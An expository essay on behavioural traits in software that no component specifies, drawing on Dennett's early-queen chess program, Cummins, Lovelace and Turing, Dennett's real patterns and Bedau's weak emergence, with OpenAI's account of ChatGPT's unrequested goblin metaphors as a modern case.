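# Unprogrammed behavioural traits in software and how far their causes can be explained

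## Programs, components and unprogrammed traits

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out on data. Programs sometimes have regular habits that nobody wrote into them. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that brings its queen out early in game after game, although none of its rules mentions doing so. In 2025 the language models behind ChatGPT began to put goblins into their metaphors, although OpenAI had never asked for them. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its search for the cause.

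Such a habit is an unprogrammed trait, meaning a stable disposition that no component of the program specifies. A component is any single part of the program, whether a rule, an instruction, a stored value or one of the numerical weights in a neural network. People disagree about whether these traits should be called "emergent", whether someone who knew every component could predict them, and whether a complete record of the machine's steps would explain them. They disagree partly because "unprogrammed" has more than one meaning.

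### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or C, and other programs translate it into machine code, the elementary operations that a processor can execute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. The intention is the users' wish for fewer nuisance calls. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it and refuse calls from listed numbers. The intention and specification are followed by an algorithm, the source code, the machine code and, at the lowest level, the physical activity of the phone.

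These are descriptions of a single phone at different levels. A programmer working on the blacklist does not need to know where it is stored in memory, though something at a lower level has to keep track of that. Many different algorithms would meet the same specification, and many different pieces of source code would implement the same algorithm, so a statement about the app can stay true while nearly everything at the lower levels changes.

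Suppose the app updates its list once a week. A call centre that switches to a new number just after an update will get through for several days, and the phone's owner may come to describe the app as slow to catch new callers. That description is true and helps the owner predict which calls will get through, but no line of the code specifies it. The slowness results from the weekly update and the fact that call centres change their numbers, which is not in the code.

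To examine a running program, we need to look at its state as well as its source code. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Alan Turing, 1950) describes a digital computer as a store, a unit that performs operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The store holds both the instructions and the numbers they work on. One sample instruction sends the machine to position 6707 for its next instruction if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise has it continue in order. With such instructions, the same code takes different paths depending on what the store holds at the time. Cummins stresses that this matters for working out what a system represents, because a general rule in the code can lead the system to construct, at run time, a specific goal that the code does not contain.

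A program is deterministic if its present state and its input together determine its next state. Turing gave the example of a wheel that turns a third of the way round every second unless a lever holds it. A table with six entries (three positions, two lever settings) covers every move the wheel can make. The Manchester computer of his day was a machine of the same kind, with about 2^165,000 possible states. Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of one short program he had set up on it.

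A language model can give different answers to the same question, but chance doesn't explain why its habits are unprogrammed, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input still has them. Part of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software then draws one at random. Answers can differ even when the software always takes the most probable token. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that a server handles many people's requests in batches, whose size changes with the load and can alter the order of the arithmetic, and with it the rounding. Engineers can remove both sources of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets the user fix the seed of the random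 draw and makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

### Rules and weights

In a rule-based program, behaviour follows from instructions that people wrote. Cummins imagines a repair program called FIXIT with a rule to check whether an appliance that doesn't start is plugged in. Anyone who reads the rule knows one thing FIXIT will tend to do.

A trained model also runs on code that people wrote, but that code is general, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A large language model has billions of them. Each unit in a neural network receives numbers x₁, x₂, … from earlier units, uses its weights w₁, w₂, … to compute the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and applies a simple function to that sum. It passes on the result, called its activation. The activations make up most of the model's run-time state and change with every input, but the weights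 stay the same.

An optimisation process sets the weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. The process uses data (a collection of examples) and a training objective (a formula that scores the model's output). For a language model, the first objective is usually to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The weights start as random numbers. The model makes predictions, and the formula gives a loss L, which is larger when the predictions are worse. For each weight w, the training program calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, then replaces w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this process an enormous number of times.

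Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as sample conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Turing saw a puzzle in the idea of a learning machine. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how they could change. He answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". This fits a neural network fairly well, since training changes the weights but not the code that runs and trains the network. He also expected the teacher of such a machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Anyone can read FIXIT's rule and understand it, but a weight of 0.0173 has no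 meaning apart from the many computations that use it.

### What counts as a trait

A trait is a stable disposition to behave in a certain way across many situations, so it can be used to predict behaviour in untested ones. Calling a disposition a trait implies nothing about an inner life. According to Cummins, a program that executes a rule has a behavioural disposition in much the same way that a rubber band has a disposition to stretch.

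Establishing a trait takes repeated evidence, because a system that draws its words at random will produce some odd outputs whatever its dispositions. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming. But in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The situation also has to vary. Users of ChatGPT could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response of any other kind. Looking only at Nerdy conversations would have greatly exaggerated the habit, but over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction. The habit was therefore a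 weak general tendency that one setting made much stronger. Word counts can also mislead. OpenAI's search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Finally, the description should correctly predict new cases. Many descriptions fit any given set of past outputs, and success on new cases distinguishes a disposition from a pattern that somebody picked out afterwards. OpenAI's evidence is weaker on this point. The company suspected that the style was spreading beyond the Nerdy setting, checked samples from outside it and found that it was. This did test a hypothesis, but the post reports no prediction about a kind of task that nobody had yet examined.

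A trait differs from a bug, which is a mismatch between a program and its specification. The call-blocking app does what its specification requires, so its slowness with new callers is not a bug by that standard, and the remedy would be to revise the specification. Some traits are also bugs, but a program that crashes on one date in the year has a bug and hardly a trait. Turing distinguished a further kind of failure, "errors of functioning", in which an electrical or mechanical fault makes the machine depart from its design. If a habit would disappear on any machine in working order, it belongs to the hardware and not to the program.

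A trait also differs from an ability, which is something a system can do when conditions favour it. Any current language model can write about goblins on request, but ChatGPT showed a trait when it brought them up without being asked.

### Three senses of "unprogrammed"

A trait is *unwritten* if nobody could read it off any single component, whether a rule, an instruction, a stored value or a weight. It is *unintended* if the builders did not set out to produce it. It is *untargeted* if the training objective does not favour it and the training examples do not contain it.

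The goblins show that a trait can be unwritten and unintended but still targeted by training. The Nerdy instruction, in the passages OpenAI quotes, calls for playful language and some enjoyment of the world's strangeness, but doesn't mention creatures. By OpenAI's account, the company gave high rewards to creature metaphors without knowing it. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. Later the words also got into the training examples. Developers reuse a model's outputs for fine-tuning, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many items that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

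The word "untargeted" is more useful if "objective" means the score that the computer calculated. If "objective" means what the designers had in mind, the reward was for nerdiness and the goblins were a by-product, but "untargeted" then only repeats "unintended".

Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". By contrast, if the model avoids mentioning goblins there, that behaviour is written and intended.

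How much each sense matters depends on the program. A rule-based program is not trained, so the question of whether a trait is untargeted does not arise, and the interesting discovery is that a trait is unwritten. That discovery is easy to make about a trained model. A language model's habit of answering French questions in French is as unwritten as the goblins were, although its builders wanted the habit and the training text was full of examples. Calling a trained model's trait unprogrammed therefore gives little information if it means only that no weight specifies the trait.

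### Lovelace's claim and Turing's surprise

The argument over what a machine can do beyond its instructions is older than working computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. In her 1843 notes on the engine (reproduced in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology), Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do what people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate one.

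Lovelace's claim is about where the operations come from. It is compatible with results that nobody foresaw, though readers easily take it to mean that nothing new could come out of the machine. A few paragraphs earlier, she points out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided people knew the series of operations. One might even invent laws for series arbitrarily and get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

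Turing first replied that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other machine of the wheel-and-lever sort. If any such machine could originate something, so could the engine. This argument doesn't show that any machine can. He then addressed a version of the objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

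He gave two reasons for this, the second more important than the first. The first, he admitted, was that he had often calculated carelessly, assuming for instance that the voltage in one place was the same as in another. A surprise of that sort comes from a false belief about the parts, so it does not show what a correct description of them would have led him to expect. The second was that people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that whoever grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Someone may know every rule of a program and still not have worked out what the rules lead to.

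Turing expected his critic to object that his surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book. That is reasonable, but a book can surprise its reader without having originated anything, so his answer doesn't refute Lovelace's claim that the machine originates nothing.

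He came closer to it in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk for BBC radio that the Turing Digital Archive dates to 15 May of that year. He granted that a machine can only do what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he denied that we must know what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". His phrasing leaves room for disagreement, because a defender of Lovelace can accept all the same facts and still prefer to say that the behaviour was implicit in the program.

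Surprise also wears off while the thing that caused it stays the same, so it is a poor sign of any property of the machine. Damper's *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction* gives the example of Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of a word in many languages is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. George Zipf was so struck by this that he attributed it to an intelligent principle of least effort. The law stopped being surprising after Benoit Mandelbrot showed that randomly typed text also obeys it and a short proof from elementary probability followed.

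When a program surprises its builders, it disproves the claim that builders must know everything their program will do. The surprise is not evidence that the trait is unwritten, because a programmer can be surprised by a rule that a colleague wrote, or that she wrote herself and forgot. Nor is familiarity with a trait evidence that someone wrote it. After a year with the call-blocking app, its owner fully expects the new callers to get through, although no line in the code specifies that they will.

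## The chess program that brings its queen out early

Dennett heard about the early queen from the designer of a rival chess program, who said, "It thinks it should get its queen out early," and added that one can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. A queen is worth far more than a knight or a bishop, so it normally has to retreat when one of them attacks it, and the opponent gains time with each attack. Anyone who has heard the remark can plan for this before the game starts, without having seen the program's code.

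In the passage Cummins quotes, Dennett adds that the program had many levels of explicit representation, none of which contained anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins agrees that the description is useful, but he wants to know what about the machine makes it true. He works through several possible versions of the program, which he calls CHESS. All of them bring the queen out early, but a programmer would have to fix each one differently.

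### Four programs with one habit

Suppose CHESS has a rule that makes it adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. The rule does not mention the queen. But those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, so in game after game CHESS writes the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN into its memory. A programmer would find that goal only if she stopped the machine during the opening and looked at what it had stored. She could fix the habit by narrowing the circumstances that trigger the rule or by exempting the queen until later in the game. It is close to the truth to say that this program "thinks" it should bring its queen out early, because it represents that goal and the goal guides its play, although the goal is temporary and not a general opinion about openings. Cummins calls this case boring and assumes that Dennett meant a program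 that never constructs the goal.

Information can also lie in the order of a program's steps. Cummins imagines a program for diagnosing faulty circuits that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitor check, the power supply must be in order, even if nothing in memory records this. He calls such information control-implicit. A version of CHESS might look at moves by its lowest-rated pieces first and go on to a higher-rated piece only if it has found no acceptable move. This version can still bring its queen out early if the programmer wrote the scoring routine for the middle and end of the game, and it rewards aggression. In an invented example, a move needs 5 points to be acceptable, while in the opening the best pawn move scores 2, the best knight move 3 and the best bishop or rook move 4. CHESS then reaches the queen on nearly every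 early turn, and if a queen move scores 6, CHESS plays it.

In this version, the habit comes from the order and the scoring together. The obvious fix is to keep the order but have the scoring routine accept weaker opening moves, so that the queen no longer comes out early. Cummins says this case comes close to Dennett's description, since the system does decide, early in the game, that only a queen move will do. It still has no goal of bringing the queen out. At the end of his paper, he says that knowledge or belief proper requires a representation that exists in the system, serves as a premise in its reasoning, and is open to evidence. No representation about bringing the queen out early meets these conditions here, so the word "thinks" is loose, but close to accurate.

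In another version, part of the explanation lies outside the machine. Cummins compares it to directions such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", which lead to his house but don't specify its location. Nobody could work that out without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. The information is domain-implicit, because the streets supply some of it. CHESS might likewise have weak tactics for controlling the centre, which strong opponents would exploit until only the queen could protect the knights. Similarly, the call-blocking app's slowness with new callers depended partly on the call centres' habits.

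Cummins says the goal of drawing out the queen belongs to the opponent here. He still counts the flaw as the program's, just as a visitor who ends up at the bus depot can rightly complain about the directions. The programmer could remove it by giving the program better tactics for the centre, without changing anything that concerns the queen. The habit might also fade with no change to the program if CHESS met only opponents too weak to exploit its tactics. "Thinks" is plainly the wrong word here, because neither the programmer nor the machine ever has the thought that the queen should come out.

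Finally, the program might simply contain the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. The habit is then programmed, and deleting that line removes it. Cummins includes the case because he thinks that even here it is wrong to say the program "thinks" its queen should come out early. CHESS represents the position of the pieces and the fact that it is early in the game, because other instructions make it record them. But it only executes the rule about the queen, and can't reason from the rule or revise it after a series of losses, so the programmer believed that the queen should come out early but CHESS does not. It would be different if the rule were an entry in memory that CHESS could consult and reassess.

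Cummins answers the objection that the instruction is stored in the computer's memory with the rest of the program. He says it is there for the interpreter, a separate program that reads instructions and carries them out. Engineers could also build CHESS directly into circuits, and it would play the same moves with no text to read. His reply depends on treating CHESS and the interpreter as two systems even when they share one machine. Programmers routinely make that distinction, but someone who divided the systems differently could describe the same hardware as representing the rule.

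### A limit of 35 users

People do not explain every unprogrammed trait as a belief. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalls a conversation about a time-sharing computer, which many people use at once from separate terminals. Two of its systems programmers told him that it coped well with up to about 35 users, but that response times rose sharply beyond that. He joked that they should find where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60. There was no such place, because the number resulted from how the whole system fitted together.

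Hofstadter does not say what slowed the machine down, but engineers of the period knew of a problem with similar symptoms. Peter Denning's *Virtual Memory* describes "thrashing", a sudden and nearly total collapse in performance once too many programs shared the main memory. Affected systems kept only part of each program in main memory and fetched the rest, in blocks called pages, from slower storage such as a disk. In the simplest case, if main memory holds M pages and each user's program needs w of them to run smoothly, M/w programs will fit. With 1,050 pages and 30 per program, the limit is 35. A thirty-sixth program forces the others to give up pages they still need, and the computer starts to spend its time fetching them back.

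Real systems were more complicated, and Denning writes that at first no one knew how to calculate the threshold. In *Thrashing*, Denning (1968) mostly blamed slow auxiliary storage and designers who insisted on simulating a large memory with a small one, rather than the users' programs. By the late 1970s engineers could prevent the collapse by guaranteeing each active program enough space for its "working set", roughly the pages it is currently using. Even after they had explained the limit, it was still not written anywhere in the software. Changing it takes more memory, faster storage or a different policy for sharing the memory, and we are not tempted to say that the computer thinks 35 users are enough.

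### The intentional stance

According to Dennett, saying that a chess program thinks something helps people predict what it will do. He describes three stances they can take to predict a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, they work from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume that it will do what its designers built it to do. From the intentional stance, they treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. Dennett applies the intentional stance liberally, and *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books notes that he sometimes extends it even to a thermostat.

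An opponent could try to predict the moves of CHESS by following the currents in its circuits (the physical stance), stepping through its instructions (the design stance), or asking how someone would play if they wanted to win and believed that the queen belongs out early (the intentional stance). In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) ranks physical predictions as the most reliable and intentional ones as the least, but the reliable ones usually take an impractical amount of computation and carry over poorly from one system to another. In chess, he says, the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with 30.

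Bringing the queen out early is hard to reconcile with a method that assumes rationality, because a fully rational player would not expose the queen in this way. The computer scientist John McCarthy addressed this problem in his notes on Dennett (SAILDART, 1981). He saw no need to ascribe perfect rationality to a chess program, so long as ascribing some ideas and goals to it makes its behaviour predictable. It would help to know, for instance, that a program values rooks no more highly than knights, or that it dislikes queen sacrifices. The designer's remark similarly assumes an ordinarily competent player and adds one quirk.

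### When a pattern is real

A prediction can succeed only if there is some order in the world to exploit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposes a test for when such order is real, and he introduces it with printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program made five black bars in each frame by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, and random noise changed some of the dots.

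Transmitting a frame by listing every dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to send "ten black, ten white, repeated" with a list of the exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the shortest possible list of exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits on average, by standard information theory, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is about 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 when 25% are. At 50%, the list takes the full 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

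The early queen can pass this test. Suppose somebody records, for each of 1,000 games, whether CHESS brought its queen out early. A plain list of yeses and noes takes 1,000 bits. If the queen came out early in 900 of the games, "early queen, except in these games" takes about 470 bits. A real pattern may have exceptions, and the designer said only that one can "usually" count on the early queen.

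Dennett also allows a choice among patterns. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern an illusion. Similarly, a chess opponent with two minutes on the clock may do better with the designer's one-sentence description than with ten pages of qualifications.

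Recognising that a system is playing chess can greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict what it will do. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid is either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. The whole grid is visible, so anyone who patiently applies the rule can predict every later state. In principle, patterns on the grid could form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Someone who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Looking for a good move is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it is the only method a person could carry out in her head.

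The test may let in too much. McAllister (2026) points out in *Is any pattern nonreal?* that data exhibit many patterns, and there has to be some way to tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Tyler Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of the pattern. If the pattern is well instantiated, a short program can compute the interpretation. This guards against interpretations so contrived that the pattern comes from the interpreter rather than the system. The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early should pass this test, since the rules of chess already settle which piece is the queen and when it has moved.

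### The charge that this is only "as if"

A critic can grant all of this and still say that the program doesn't really think anything. The philosopher John Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program by itself cannot constitute a mind, because programs are purely formal and minds have intrinsic mental content. Jerry Fodor objected on different grounds. He held, as Dennett reports in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), that beliefs are real states with definite contents that help cause behaviour. If Fodor's standard applied to CHESS, the attribution would require an inner state with the right content, and of the four versions only the one that constructs the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN comes close.

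In *True Believers*, Dennett takes a position between the view that having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus, and the view that it is a matter of interpretation, like having style or talent. A passage from the same essay, quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, imagines a Martian that predicts human affairs by charting physical paths in all their branches. Without the intentional stance, the Martian would find it marvellous and inexplicable when an ordinary human prediction came true, because it would have missed a pattern that persists through endless physical variation. *Real Patterns* compares this with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett says that no one has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

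This is a good reply to anyone who says that the habit exists only in the observer's mind. It is a weaker reply to Searle, whose argument concerns mental content and would not count against the habit. "CHESS tends to bring its queen out early" and "CHESS thinks it should" make nearly the same predictions about the queen, and successful bets support the first at least as well as the second. Dennett goes further and says that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power. Defenders of the exclusion argument deny this because they think the underlying physical causes are already sufficient to produce the effects.

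Cummins has a different complaint. He agrees that it can be right to describe a system by information it doesn't represent anywhere, but he objects to doing so without asking how the description relates to the machinery. His repair program FIXIT can illustrate the difference. One version stores a rule about checking the plug. Another stores only the belief that unplugged appliances don't start, and must infer what to do. Both check the plug, but the second will be slower and make different kinds of error.

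Dennett answers this in *Real Patterns* with a second set of frames, which look much like the first but were made by the reverse process. He started with soft clusters of black dots and sharpened them into bars with a procedure that chose the dots' colours by majority within small groups of neighbours. You can tell the two sets apart by looking closely, because the edges in the second set more often fall a dot too far to the left or right. Dennett argues that it can be rational to ignore this difference and call both sets "bar code".

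That seems right for an opponent at the board, as long as conditions stay the same. But a trait is supposed to support predictions about untested situations, and in those the four versions of CHESS behave differently. Against weak players, the version with poor tactics for the centre may keep its queen back while the others bring theirs out. If a programmer changes the ratings so that a rook outranks the queen, the version that deploys its highest-rated piece will bring out a rook, while the version with the explicit instruction will still bring out its queen. Such a test is an intervention, in which the experimenter sets one variable from outside to see what else changes. The designer's remark predicts the ordinary games of all four programs equally well, but it does not predict the results of these tests.

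## Weak and strong emergence in programs

People often call a habit like the early queen "emergent". Some mean that it follows from the program's rules in a way nobody could see at a glance, which is roughly weak emergence. Others mean that it goes beyond anything the rules could produce, which is strong emergence. The philosopher Bedau (1997) begins *Weak Emergence* with two features that emergent phenomena seem to share. They consist of and arise from underlying processes, yet are somehow autonomous from them. A tornado, for example, consists of air and water molecules but behaves as a unit. Bedau admits that the two features look inconsistent, and he wants a definition that keeps both without mystery.

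### Derivable, but only by simulation

Bedau considers a system S made of many small parts. Its microstate is the complete state of all the parts at one moment. A macrostate P is a property of the whole system that is made up entirely of the states of its parts, and many microstates usually share it. The microdynamic D is the rule that takes the system from one microstate to the next. The external conditions are everything else that affects the parts, namely the starting state, any input from outside and, if the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. To simulate S, we begin with the starting state, apply D repeatedly, feed in the other external conditions as they occur, and check whether P has appeared.

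P is weakly emergent if it can be derived from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation. This depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. Bedau says that a being with unlimited powers of calculation would still have to simulate, though it would do so much faster than we do. Weak emergence therefore doesn't fade with familiarity, as Turing's surprise does.

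In the chess program, the microstate is the content of the computer's memory, the instructions supply D, and the opponent's moves are external conditions. If the program contains an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early, the habit is not weakly emergent, because anyone can derive it by reading the instruction. The habit is probably not weakly emergent in the version that deploys its highest-rated piece either, since a reader who knows the ratings and the triggering circumstances can derive it with a little reasoning. The version with weak tactics for the centre is a better candidate, because playing the games may be the only way to find out what strong opponents will force it to do. A trait can therefore be unwritten without being weakly emergent. The limit of 35 users is another example, at least in the simplest case, where one division gives the answer.

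### A pattern of five cells

Bedau's main illustration is Conway's Game of Life, where a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive and a living cell survives with two or three. You can work out the future of some patterns by hand. In a two-by-two block, every living cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. A glider is a five-cell pattern that returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Working through those four steps is enough to predict what a glider on an empty grid will do at any later step.

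The R pentomino also has five cells: two in the top row, two in the middle row and one at the bottom, roughly in the shape of a letter r. In the first step its central cell, which has four living neighbours, dies and two empty corners come alive, making six cells. After the second step there are seven. Some patterns grow without limit, such as a "glider gun", which keeps emitting new gliders. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino does too is to run it. It throws out debris and gliders, and after 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Escaped gliders keep travelling, but each always has five cells, so the total stops growing.

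Bedau counts this limit on growth as weakly emergent. He knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to derive it, but he thinks the claim has enough empirical support. The lack of any known shortcut is some evidence, but his definition sets the much stronger condition that no shortcut exists. Computational irreducibility, the absence of any method quicker than running the process, is the general form of that condition. Deriving the limit also takes a little ordinary reasoning beyond the simulation, because somebody has to recognise at step 1,103 that what remains will only repeat itself in all later steps.

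Observers can still find laws about behaviour that they can't derive. Bedau suggests that a grid "quickly" produces a glider if, within 100 steps, it shows one that survives for at least 12. One of his random starting grids had produced no glider after 115 steps, while another had one after 26. In general, nobody can tell by inspecting a starting grid whether it will produce a glider quickly, but anyone can run many random grids and count how many do. If 900 out of 1,000 did (an invented figure), the probability for a random grid would be about 0.9, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.01. An observer could then predict that the next random grid would probably produce a glider quickly, without running it. The remark that a chess program usually brings its queen out early is a law of the same kind, because people can discover and use it without deriving it from the code.

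### A population that adjusts its mutation rate

In a model by the physicist Norman Packard, a consistent trait belongs to the population as a whole. Bedau describes a two-dimensional world in which simulated agents look for resources. An agent's genes determine how it reacts to what it senses nearby. Agents that find enough resources survive and reproduce, and their genes sometimes mutate when passed to their offspring. Agents also use up resources and collide with each other, so each agent's environment depends partly on what the others do.

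In early experiments, researchers fixed one mutation rate for the whole population. If the rate was too low, the population tended to freeze at whatever strategy it already had, and if it was too high, the gene pool became a constantly changing mix of unrelated strategies. The transition lay roughly between 0.001 and 0.01, and populations were most successful at rates around or just below it. This suggested that evolution works best with enough mutation to produce new strategies but not so much that it destroys the population's memory of old ones.

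Bedau and a colleague, Robert Seymour, then gave each agent an extra gene that set the agent's mutation rate and could itself mutate. The rates showed no trend when these genes drifted at random, but fell under natural selection. In a typical run, they were fairly high for the first 20,000 steps, fell during the next 20,000 and then stayed mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. As the rates fell, the agents left fewer resources uneaten, which showed that they were gathering them more efficiently.

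If balance is the explanation, a population that suddenly loses everything it has learned should need more innovation, and its mutation rate should rise. At step 333,333 of one run, the researchers randomly scrambled the sensorimotor genes (which link sensing to action) of every living agent. Uneaten resources increased sharply, and the average mutation rate then rose. By the time the rate peaked, the agents had recovered much of their efficiency, and both uneaten resources and the mutation rate eventually returned to their earlier levels. Bedau reports that this happened regularly under these conditions.

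This is better evidence of a trait than a series of similar outputs would be, because a hypothesis about the population correctly predicted the result of an intervention. The trait was also not programmed, since each agent carries its own mutation rate but the program has no instruction to raise the population's rate when the population has lost its knowledge.

There is less evidence that the trait is weakly emergent. Bedau argues that the interactions among agents are too numerous and too far from additive for anyone to derive the result without simulation, but he offers no proof. The balance hypothesis also gave the direction of the change without simulating it, which is consistent with his definition because the hypothesis drew on earlier runs and was not derived from the agents' rules. Someone who has watched enough runs can often predict the next one, even if the result can be derived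 only by simulation.

### Attempts to narrow the definition

Bedau accepts that weak emergence is the rule rather than the exception. Even a knife's capacity to slice bread may be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules, and the Game of Life contains many arbitrary macrostates that nobody can derive without running it. He replies that scientists have to pick out the interesting cases. Other philosophers have looked for a definition that does more to separate these cases from the rest.

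On a much simpler definition, a property is emergent if the whole has it and none of its parts do. Huneman (2008) objects in *Emergence Made Ontological?* that this makes ordinary properties such as colour and volume emergent. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a more careful version, on which a property is emergent if it is not just an aggregate of the parts. An aggregate property has to survive swapping or regrouping the parts, and the parts must not help or hinder each other. Huneman answers that almost no property except mass passes all these tests, so almost every other property would be emergent. The simpler definition has the same problem with software, since no single instruction in a sorting program sorts a list, but few people would call the program's ability to sort emergent.

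Huneman prefers a criterion like Bedau's but applies it to processes rather than patterns. He describes a row of alternating black and white cells that swap colours at every step. No cell contains the pattern, but you can work out the state at step n just from whether n is odd or even. The same blinking pattern can also appear at the end of a simulation of people who imitate their neighbours, where there may be no such shortcut for predicting it. Huneman would call the pattern emergent only in the second setting. Similarly, two chess programs might bring their queens out equally often, though only one does so through a process that has no shortcut.

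Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of societies, doubted that the word "emergence" was useful. He argued that an adequate description of a bee includes how it interacts with other bees, so describing the individual bee correctly also accounts for the hive. Huneman replies that every result of a simulation follows from letting the agents act on their rules, but only some results can also be derived in a shorter way. He calls a result "emergent" only if there is no shorter way to derive it.

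Neither Bedau's definition nor Huneman's criterion rules out randomness by itself. A grid can pass through a series of patternless states, each of which may be derivable only by simulation. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore adds Dennett's test for real patterns, which requires the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing every cell.

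Berenstain's example is a grid of 12 by 12 cells, 28 of them black. A full list takes 144 bits, and Berenstain puts a shorter description at 29 bits. The 29-bit figure omits the bits needed to specify where the black cells are. By the formula for listing exceptions, that takes about 144 × H(28/144), or 102 bits, where H is the binary entropy. The grid is still compressible, but the corrected figure depends only on the number of black cells, so a grid with 28 black cells scattered at random would also count as compressible.

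Berenstain uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, to keep compressibility from depending on anyone's interests. But by this measure, any state that Life reaches from a simple start within a modest number of steps is compressible, however disordered it looks. For example, "run the R pentomino for 500 steps" is a very short program that exactly reproduces the debris present after 500 steps. The compressibility requirement can exclude a patternless state only if the disorder came from outside, for example from a random starting grid. Berenstain also borrows from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross the condition that a real pattern must carry over to unobserved cases. This condition does more to exclude noise, and every trait meets it by definition.

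The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects instead that we can't infer what exists from what people can derive. Berenstain answers that some limits apply to every possible reasoner. Georg Cantor, for instance, proved that nobody, however intelligent, can pair off the natural numbers with the real numbers. The comparison supports Bedau's claim that weak emergence is objective, but it doesn't show that a weakly emergent macrostate has any causal independence, which Wilson also wants.

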